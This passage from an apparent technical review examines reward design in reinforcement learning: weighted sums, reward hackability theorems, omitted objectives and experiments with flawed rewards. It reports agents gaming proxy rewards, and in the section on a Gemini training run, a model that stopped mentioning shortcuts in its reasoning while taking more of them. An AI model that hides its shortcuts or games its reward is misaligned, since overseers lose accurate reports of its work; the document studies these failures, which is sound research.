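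The mines can be plotted as points on a graph, with copper on the horizontal axis and zinc on the vertical. For a given $w$, all points that earn the same reward lie on a straight line, and $w$ sets its slope. The best policy is the last point the line touches as it moves outwards without turning. The line joining the mines at (10, 0) and (0, 10) passes through (5, 5). A mixed mine at (6, 6) lies outside that line, so it is the best choice for some values of $w$. A mixed mine at (4, 4) lies inside it, so whatever the value of $w$, one of the other two mines earns more. The front is concave at such a point. Roijers and colleagues use the term "convex hull" for the policies that are best under at least one set of weights, which excludes the mixed mine at (4, 4).

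A designer who keeps getting too much copper or too much zinc will naturally try weights in between, but no weight selects (4, 4). Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues use a benchmark in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* in which a submarine trades the value of sunken treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Ten deterministic policies (policies that never choose at random) lie on the Pareto front, and a weighted sum can select only four of them.

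Evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced trade-offs, even when the front has no dent. In tests on a convex front, *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) found that the policies chosen by a weighted sum bunched towards the two ends.

How much this matters depends on the task. *Harmony Harness* (2026), a method for improving the software that surrounds an AI agent, uses a rule that can reach concave parts of a front. But on one of its benchmarks the objectives hardly conflicted, and by the last generation one design was best on both. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compares a weighted sum with a method that can reach any part of the front, in an experiment on making a classifier less biased. The two fronts looked similar, although it took more weight settings to cover the front with the weighted sum. The geometry means that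 a weighted sum can miss a compromise, but a designer has to look at the actual policies to find out whether it does.

### Alternating between extremes

The company could also send its equipment to the copper mine one day and the zinc mine the next. That averages 5 tonnes of each metal, which beats the mixed mine's 4. Roijers and colleagues give an example of this kind, adapted from White (1982). With a discount factor $\gamma$, a company that alternates and starts with copper has discounted totals of

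$$\frac{10}{1-\gamma^2} \;\text{copper} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{10\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \;\text{zinc},$$

while the mixed mine gives $4/(1-\gamma)$ of each. Alternating is better on both metals whenever $\gamma$ is above 2/3. At 0.9 the totals are 52.6 and 47.4, against 40 and 40. Choosing a mine at random each day fills the dent in the same way.

But the weighted sum gives the agent no reason to alternate. At $w = 0.5$, alternating earns the same as staying at either extreme, and at any other weight it earns less than staying at the better extreme.

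The designer may not want an average, either. Vamplew and colleagues contrast a delivery company, which cares about its average time and fuel use over many trips, with a patient, who cares about the effects of a single treatment. If a policy gives half the patients an effective drug with severe side effects and the other half a mild drug that does nothing, the average effectiveness and side effects are moderate, but no patient receives a moderate treatment.

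### Nominal and effective weights

The effect of each weight in the formula depends on the units of the reward it multiplies. The better mixed mine, at (6, 6), is best for $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. If the program records copper in kilograms and zinc in tonnes, that range becomes about 0.0007 to 0.0015. At a weight of 0.5, which looks balanced, the company then digs only copper.

Engineers usually deal with this by rescaling each objective to a similar range. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) compares three ways of scalarising the objectives when designing load-bearing structures. It found all three sensitive to the objectives' ranges and rescaled the objectives by their approximate extent. In reinforcement learning, the range depends on policies that the agent may not have found yet. If the agent discovers a way to earn ten times as much reward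 from one term, that term will have ten times the influence, even if its weight stays the same.

The timing of rewards also changes their influence. Suppose the company gets its reward for copper at once and its reward for zinc 20 steps later, with a discount factor of 0.95. Each tonne of zinc then counts as $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ tonnes, and the mixed mine at (6, 6) is best when $w$ is between 0.19 and 0.35. With equal weights, the company again mines only copper.

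Small rewards that arrive constantly can outweigh a large one that arrives rarely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that earns a large reward $M$ at its final goal and then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The designer's reward also gives a little value to an intermediate step, and an agent that stays there averages $M/20$ per step. If each trip to the final goal takes 1,000 steps, going there repeatedly averages only $M/1000$. Staying at the intermediate step therefore earns fifty times as much per step, even though its reward is only a twentieth of the main one.

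Rare rewards are also harder to learn from. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must adapt to different preferences, includes a problem where one objective gives reward much less often than the others. Agents can fail to reach the best values of that objective even when their preferences favour it, so a designer can't judge the weights from the trained agent's behaviour alone.

Correcting the units or the timing can restore the intended weights, but it can't make the mixed mine at (4, 4) the best choice under a weighted sum. Rescaling stretches the graph along one axis and keeps straight lines straight, so a point inside the dent stays inside it.

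An emotion-like state that changes the weights can cause the same jumps while the agent is running. With the mixed mine at (4, 4), a fear or mood variable that moves $w$ from 0.55 to 0.75 has no effect on the best policy, while one that moves it from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses it. If the variable hovers around 0.5, the agent may keep switching. The size of the change in behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in emotion. (Trained agents show such jumps as well.)

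### Why two different rewards almost always disagree

Skalse and colleagues show that even slightly wrong weights are almost never a safe substitute for the right ones under their strict definition, which counts a pair of rewards as hackable if some change of policy increases one and decreases the other.

Their argument starts from the fact that the value of a policy is linear in what the policy does. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the average number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Then

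$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a).$$

The policy determines the visit counts, and the reward $R$ only determines what each visit is worth.

The proof is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose a policy and then stick to it. Suppose two rewards never rank any two policies in strictly opposite orders, and neither gives every policy the same value. Then the two rewards have a best policy in common and a worst policy in common. Consider the lotteries in which the agent follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the lottery's value rises steadily under both rewards, so under each reward any other policy $\pi$ has the same value as exactly one lottery.

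Suppose $\pi$ is as good as the lottery with $\lambda = 0.3$ under the first reward and the one with $\lambda = 0.5$ under the second. The lottery with $\lambda = 0.4$ is then better than $\pi$ under the first reward and worse under the second, which contradicts the assumption. The two values of $\lambda$ must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies the same way.

An agent whose policy looks only at the current state can't remember a coin toss. In a corridor, an agent that tosses once between "always left" and "always right" reaches one end, while an agent that tosses at every step wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues therefore prove the result separately for such policies, using the visit counts. It holds for any set of policies that leaves room for small variations in every direction, so excluding policies that earn a low reward or are very random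 does not avoid it.

Their theorem does not apply to a finite set of policies, as the mines show. With the mixed mine at (4, 4), a copper weight of 0.65 gives the copper, mixed and zinc mines rewards of 6.5, 4 and 3.5. A weight of 0.7 gives 7, 4 and 3. The order is the same, so if the company must pick one mine and stay there, a choice that increases its reward under one weighting cannot reduce it under the other. But if the company can also choose at random, it could go to the copper mine with probability 0.2 and to the zinc mine otherwise. Its average output would be (2, 8), which earns 4.1 under the first weighting and 3.8 under the second. This is better than the mixed mine under the first weighting and worse under the second, so the pair is hackable.

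Any change in the ratio of the weights therefore creates a reversal somewhere, unless the terms never trade off against each other. The reversal may be harmless. Digging copper is the best policy under both 0.65 and 0.7, so an agent trained to the optimum would behave identically under either. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and suggest a looser version that ignores reversals where the loss is below a small threshold.

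A large jump in behaviour can likewise cause only a small loss. If the right weight is 0.49 and the designer sets 0.51, the company digs copper instead of zinc and loses only 0.2 out of 5.1 by the right weighting. The loss is large when the intended objective is not a weighted sum. If the owner cares about whichever client gets less, both extremes are worth 0 and the mixed mine is worth 4, but no weight will make the agent choose the mixed mine.

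### Objectives left out altogether

Leaving an objective out of the reward gives it a weight of zero. Designers routinely do this because they can't list everything they care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when such an omission is certain to do harm.

In their model, $L$ numbers describe the state of the world $s$, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. The robot maximises a proxy that rises with only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can only reach states where a cost function $C(s)$, which also rises with every number, is at most zero. Each number has a lowest possible value, and the utility, proxy and cost functions are all continuous.

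If this process settles, every quantity left out of the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further, use the freed resources to raise a quantity in the proxy, and score higher.

That may or may not be a disaster. Their main theorem needs a further condition, which is that for every level of utility $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

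is compact. Roughly, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either unaffordable or worse than $u$. This tends to be true when each extra unit of something good brings less benefit or costs more than the last. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push the person down to it or below, provided that an omitted number can fall far enough. The converse also holds. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that escapes this result however low the omitted numbers can go.

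Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and can't fall below 0. The system can first raise revenue and engagement with spare resources. If it then lowers diversity and well-being at equal rates to raise them further, the total peaks at 20, with all four scores at 5. The proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are both 7.1 and the other two are 0. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

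In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts that omitted values end at their minimum but raises two objections to the condition. First, the condition doesn't guarantee harm in a given case, because the minimum may not be low enough. Suppose utility is $x + y$, the proxy counts only $x$, and the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, with neither number negative. The agent ends at about (4.25, 0), where utility is about 4.25. That is a loss if it started from (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a gain if it started from (2, 2), where utility is 4. Second, the condition excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although a proxy can clearly fail when utility has one.

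Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted value is above its minimum today and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. If the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition is easier to check against a real case than compactness, and it makes clear what a designer has to believe before worrying about an omission. Both arguments concern the long run, so neither predicts how soon the harm begins.

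Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how a changing reward can avoid the problem. At regular intervals, a person gives the robot a new proxy containing the values that matter most and least at the margin, and the robot holds everything else constant. With some additional assumptions about the shapes of $U$ and $C$, this process leads to the best possible state. Neth points out that this requires measuring each value and how much it matters, and that people who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

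The result is still relevant to affect-modulated goal systems because it gives a formal argument for re-weighting goals as conditions change. The re-weighting works because the new weights follow what the person currently cares about. An emotion-like variable that follows the agent's own battery level or recent prediction errors is not guaranteed to match the person's priorities.

### Can a single number express every goal?

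Two papers from 2021 disagree about whether agents should have a single reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities can arise from maximising one reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. A designer who instead gave it a separate goal for each ability would have to explain how the abilities fit together.

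Silver and colleagues' best evidence is the game program AlphaZero. Earlier research on Go treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and combining the results proved very difficult. AlphaZero's only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game, and it learned all of these abilities as parts of a single strategy. They add that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, so they regard multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases.

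Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They point out that a weighted combination can't select policies in a concave part of the Pareto front. Some preferences also can't be expressed as one number, such as a strict priority in which no amount of speed makes up for any loss of safety. (If there are only finitely many policies, a large enough weight on safety has the same effect.)

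They also argue that an agent with separate rewards can adapt faster. If the price of zinc doubles, an agent that learned only the total reward for each mine has to learn again, while one that learned the copper and zinc yields separately can work out the new best choice at once. Separate rewards also let people see which trade-off led to a bad decision, and correct it.

Their biological argument is that animals have no fixed exchange rate between needs. Food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, and an animal must respond to pain within moments but can put off eating for hours. This argument is not decisive, because a single reward can also depend on the agent's internal state. The homeostatic rewards described earlier, for example, make charging valuable only when the battery is low.

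The geometric argument has a similar limit, because it applies only to weighted sums and not to every reward that is a single number. If the mining company's reward each evening were the smaller of its two outputs, the mixed mine would be the best choice, because it would earn 4 and the other two options would earn 0. Roijers and colleagues accept that designers can often convert several objectives into one in this way, but warn that the reward may then depend on everything the agent has earned so far, which can make the problem too large to solve.

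The remaining case against a single reward is strong and mostly practical. Someone has to choose the formula before training, and Roijers and colleagues note that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives. Learning the value of each objective separately is especially useful when an agent's emotions keep changing its weights.

The two papers also address partly different questions. Silver and colleagues ask where abilities come from, and suggest that many different rewards would produce much the same abilities. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects and so learns to quarry stone, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.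 If Silver and colleagues are right that abilities hardly depend on the reward, an agent's competence is not evidence that its designers chose a good reward.

### Problems with non-linear rules

A designer can replace the weighted sum with a rule that can select policies in the dent in the front. The Chebyshev rule, for example, scores each policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal and selects the policy with the lowest score. If the ideal is 10 tonnes of each metal and both weights are 0.5, the copper and zinc mines each score 5 and the mixed mine at (4, 4) scores 3, so the rule selects the mixed mine. Another option is a concave utility, which gives less credit for each extra unit.

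One problem with non-linear rules is that the right action can depend on what the agent has already earned, so its state must include those rewards. Roijers and colleagues consider an agent that wants to maximise the smaller of two totals and must choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already earned (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has earned (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5), since the other choice would leave it with (9, 4). In the paper with the submarine benchmark, Vamplew and colleagues add that with discounting the state must also include the time.

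They then describe a failure they call value function interference. Many algorithms learn the average return of each action on each objective and apply the rule to those averages. Suppose a contractor sends the equipment to the copper mine or the zinc mine at random each day, and the company wants to maximise the smaller of the day's two outputs. The average output is (5, 5), which the algorithm rates at 5, above the mixed mine's 4. But one of the outputs is zero every day, so the true utility of using the contractor is 0.

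Vamplew and colleagues tested a case with three objectives, where the utility is twice the first minus the product of the other two. One action returns (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes have a utility of 9. Their average is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5. The second action always returns (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 7. They ran 100 trials of 500 episodes at each of many settings. All but one of the trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or less ended with the second action, which is worse.

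The same error can occur in a deterministic environment. If two later actions are equally good and the agent picks between them at random, it learns the average of their values as the value of the step before. When the team changed the algorithm to always choose the lower-numbered of two equal actions, agents learned the wrong policy in 1,493 fewer trials, almost 30 percent of the total. They still learned it in many others, probably because the action an agent rates best also changes during learning. A weighted sum avoids this error because averaging before or after taking the weighted sum gives the same result.

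Non-linear rules can also be sensitive to overestimation. Learning algorithms often overestimate the value of every action, which doesn't change the choice made by a weighted sum if all the estimates are too high by the same amount. Vamplew and colleagues tested this with the ten submarine policies and a rule that maximises treasure among the policies that meet a time limit. With a limit of 13 steps, a policy that takes 14 steps ranks eighth. When they added 2.5 to every estimate, that policy appeared to meet the limit and moved to first place. With equal errors, the Chebyshev rule made fewer mistakes than the time-limit rule, and the weighted sum made none. When the errors differed between policies, all three rules made mistakes. The weighted sum chose the wrong policy least often, although the Chebyshev rule lost slightly less utility when the errors were large.

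One remedy is to learn the whole range of possible returns for each action instead of the average. The agent would then know that the contractor's days are always (10, 0) or (0, 10) and could rate them correctly. Another remedy, by Cai and colleagues (2023), uses a form of potential-based shaping to convert the utility of the agent's running total at each step into an ordinary single reward. This removes the interference because the agent learns the utility directly, but it also removes the separate estimates that let an agent adapt when its weights change.

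## Experiments with reward terms that were badly weighted, missing or misapplied

A wrong weight may do no harm or may reverse an agent's behaviour, and designers can rarely predict which from theory alone. Several teams have therefore trained agents on rewards with known flaws, or checked rewards that other researchers had written, and measured the effects.

### A car that stays in the valley

*A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Nguyen, 2018) describes the simplest case, in which a simulated car has to escape from a valley. The car's engine is too weak to drive it straight out, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gather speed. At each step the agent can accelerate forwards, accelerate backwards or do nothing. It receives a penalty of −1 for every time step and another −1 for every acceleration, with separate weights for time, forward acceleration and backward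 acceleration. An episode ends when the car escapes or after 100 steps.

Nguyen tried six sets of weights. With the three that gave time a weight of zero, the agent learned to do nothing. Without a time penalty, a car that never accelerates has a total penalty of zero, and no policy can do better.

Nguyen blamed a weight on time that was "too low", although none of the six sets gave time a small positive weight. A small weight could fail too. Suppose the car can escape in 60 steps, accelerating on 40 of them. With a weight of $w_t$ on time and $w_a$ on acceleration, the total penalty without discounting is $60w_t + 40w_a$ for escaping and $100w_t$ for staying put. Escaping is better only if $w_t$ is larger than $w_a$. With discounting, $w_t$ must be larger still, because the accelerations come early and the saved time comes at the end. If a fear variable raised the weight on acceleration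 above the weight on time, the car would stay put until the fear subsided.

### Nine flawed rewards and agents of different sizes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed training rewards for four simulations and scored every trained agent by a separate true reward. They sorted the flaws into three kinds:

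- Misweighting: the reward has the right terms but the wrong balance between them.
- Ontological error: the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- Error of scope: the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

For each reward they trained neural networks of different sizes, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times as big as the smallest.

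| Simulation | Flaw in the training reward | Kind | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
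| Pandemic | Health costs weighted too little | Misweighting | No |
| Pandemic | Political costs left out | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Atari game | Smooth movement weighted too little | Misweighting | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting included | Ontological | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

Only one of the four misweightings did harm, compared with four of the other five flaws. Nine hand-made cases are too few to show that wrong weights are generally safer than wrong terms, and the categories overlap, since leaving out political costs is the same as giving them a weight of zero.

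The clearest of the sudden drops happened in a simulation of cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The agent controlled a few cars among many simulated human drivers. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the training reward favoured a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road.

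A made-up example shows why stopping earns more reward. Suppose there are ten cars on the motorway and one on the slip road. If the car on the slip road merges, all eleven drive at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other ten can drive at 25, which raises the average over all eleven to 22.7 even though one car never leaves the slip road.

Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition. Below a certain network size, the agents behave acceptably, and the trend shows no sign of the coming drop. The sudden change in behaviour resembles the mining company's switch from zinc to copper after a small change in weights, except that here the reward stays the same and the agent's ability changes.

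In the pandemic simulation, the agent tightened or loosened social distancing in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restriction low. They did worse on the true reward because it also counted the political cost of restricting people before many were visibly ill. Their policy would count as a success if only health and the economy mattered.

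Whether the glucose simulation shows a failure depends even more on whose objective counts as the true one. The agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and its training reward measured the risk of dangerously low or high blood sugar. The true reward was the expected cost to a patient who could not easily afford treatment. An emergency visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin cost $0.32, so extra insulin saved money only if it took fewer than about 4,200 units to prevent one visit. The larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall.

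The result in the Atari game *Riverraid* was more reassuring. The agent flew a plane and earned reward for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game's own score, which comes mostly from destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less but flew so much better that they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. Some agents, however, found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game carried on, so they survived without shooting by staying still, like the car in the valley.

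Network size is only a rough measure of ability, so the team also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their information. In the Atari game, the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement had looked harmless as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the training reward hardly changed. More widespread testing in the pandemic simulation also lowered the true reward slightly.

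Most of these bad rewards would have passed a check for correlation with the true reward. When Pan and colleagues compared each bad reward with the true one over 30 runs of each agent, the correlation was usually positive, and it often stayed high in agents whose true reward had dropped. Only rewarding average speed at the merge produced a negative correlation.

They also tested whether a program could spot the bad agents without seeing the true reward. The program measured how differently an unknown agent and a trusted agent of moderate ability acted in the same situations. Its score was the chance of ranking a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50 percent. One method of measuring the difference scored 88 percent in the pandemic simulation but only 57 percent when the traffic reward covered too small an area. Every method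 scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tests. Each test had only 10 to 23 agents, which one member of the team had labelled acceptable or problematic.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) include the misleading correlation in their definition of reward hacking. They argue that a designer chooses a proxy because it seems to match the intended objective under some familiar behaviour, such as ordinary human driving. They call this familiar behaviour the base policy. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

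This definition is narrower than the one by Skalse and colleagues, which almost any pair of different rewards satisfies. The true reward with its sign reversed does not count as a proxy, and a harmful change of policy counts as hacking only if the result is worse than the base policy. The drawback is that an agent can miss most of the true reward it could have earned and still not count as hacking, as long as it beats the base policy.

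Average speed is a good proxy for traffic flow when cars drive normally, but not when a car waits forever on a slip road. Under this definition, the agent should therefore improve the proxy without straying too far from the states and actions that the base policy visits.

Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of time that the trained policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and let $\mu_0(s,a)$ be the same share for the base policy $\pi_0$. The chi-squared divergence measures how far apart they are:

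$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1.$$

It is zero if the two policies spend their time identically, and it grows very large if the trained policy often does something that the base policy almost never does. As before, let $J_1$ be the value of a policy by the proxy and $J_2$ its value by the true reward, here as averages per step. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

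$$\frac{J_2(\pi) - J_2(\pi_0)}{\sigma_2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_1(\pi) - J_1(\pi_0)}{\sigma_1} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. Suppose drivers under the base policy stop on slip roads 1 percent of the time, the trained cars do so 50 percent of the time, and the policies otherwise behave alike. Then $\chi^2$ is about 24 and its square root is 4.9. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy has to rise by more than $0.6 \times 4.9 \approx 3$ standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement. A weaker correlation would require a larger rise.

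Chatbot developers already keep a model near its starting point during training, but they usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and apply it to the model's choice of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend changing both the measure and what it is applied to. KL divergence grows slowly when behaviour becomes very unusual. If drivers under the base policy stopped only 0.01 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the KL divergence in the example would rise from 1.6 to 3.9, while $\chi^2$ would rise from 24 to about 2,500.

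Comparing states instead of actions matters because small differences in action can add up. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost the same as the base policy when their doses are compared, but after many steps the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. This may also explain some of the failures in Pan and colleagues' detection tests, since their programs compared actions.

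The experiments reused the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations and added a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
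|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone was disastrous everywhere. The penalty on actions prevented the disasters but hardly improved on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulations. With the $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions, the agents made about 85 percent of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose, taking the agent trained on the true reward as the standard, but only 11 percent in the pandemic simulation. (The tomato robot did better than the one trained on the true reward, so that standard is not a strict upper limit.)

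These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer could not normally measure. Their formula suggests a strength, but it depends on the unknown correlation $r$. However, the recommended penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, so a guess is less likely to go badly wrong.

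Laidlaw and colleagues also reversed the rewards that Pan and colleagues had used for glucose control, so the results aren't a repeat of the earlier experiment. Health became the true reward, and the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. Both pairs of rewards produce hacking, which suggests that the problem is optimising one concern without the other, whichever one the designer had in mind.

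### A penalty that reached the wrong text

A penalty can fail because the training program applies it to the wrong thing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which this happened by accident. The penalty was for shortcuts, meaning solutions that score well without doing the task properly, but it ended up affecting the text in which the model reasons before it answers. The model could then reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

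According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by the model's wording would have seen a large improvement.

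In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in shortcuts, which may have had other causes.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for flaws in published reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied 10 in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information.

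One test compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that contained enough information for the test gave the crash a higher total reward.

Rewarding progress can easily make crashing score higher than staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres on a 10-kilometre route and loses 40 points for a collision. A car that crashes halfway scores $50 - 40 = 10$ points, while a parked car scores 0.

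Raising the penalty to 150 puts the trips in the right order, since crashing now earns −100. The reward may still tolerate far too much risk. Knox and colleagues therefore ask how likely a successful trip must be before driving is worth as much as staying parked. If $p$ is that probability, then

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

where $G$ is the total reward for a trip. In the example, arriving earns 100 and crashing earns −100, so $p$ is one half. The car would do better to drive than to stay parked even if it crashed on nearly every second trip, or about once every 15 kilometres.

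Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would have scored higher by driving than by staying parked. The comparison is rough, because the teenager's crash rate is an estimate, made by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. One of the nine rewards was also for a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard. These caveats matter little given the size of the gap.

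A practical reason to set a low collision penalty is that an agent crashes constantly when it starts to learn, and with a realistic penalty it might learn to stay parked, as Nguyen's car did. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent improves until it reflects what the designer wants.

Most of the rewards mixed these two purposes. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping rewards, such as a bonus for staying in the middle of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty makes the car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the eight such papers they studied in detail separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping could change the best policy. Knox and colleagues also warn against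 counting the same harm twice. A reward that includes both a collision penalty and the cost of repairs counts damage to the car under both, and the designer may not notice how heavy the combined weight is.

### Thirty experts and an agent with two needs

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, adjusted the weights and tried again. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design rewards this way. Most were doctoral students, and all had taken an in-depth course in reinforcement learning or used it in research.

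The task, called Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Drinking ends its thirst, but on each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry, so drinking helps only by letting it eat.

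The experts had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Although any of the available algorithms could learn from the score alone, which was 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise, 97 percent of the experts added shaping.

Sixteen of the 30 experts (53 percent) submitted a reward whose best policy did not solve the task in every layout of the grid. One expert ranked the four possible states from best to worst and assigned rewards to match: 1 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

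Each reward value looks sensible by itself, and the problem appears only when the rewards are added up over time. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids used. On a lucky trip, the agent walks to the food without getting thirsty, eats about ten times before thirst returns, and then walks back thirsty. It earns roughly $9 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 1 - 9 \times 1 = 3.7$ over 28 steps, whereas drinking for all 28 steps earns $28 \times 0.3 = 8.4$.

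Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of the experts rated how good each state was, while only 30 percent mentioned how rewards build up over time. Some mistakes showed only in certain layouts. Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. Anyone who rewards an agent for meeting several internal needs could make the same mistake, because relieving one need can become worth more than the activity it was supposed to make possible.

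The study also examined whether experts had tuned their rewards to one algorithm. Twenty-two experts had tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 (68 percent) had rejected a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With the DDQN algorithm, one expert's rejected reward kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, compared with 0.2 for the final choice.

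The 68 percent figure calls for some caution because a rejected reward counted as better if it gained 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or only four per episode. The test also disregarded the expert's choice of algorithm, so some of these final rewards may have been excellent for the task the experts were working on.

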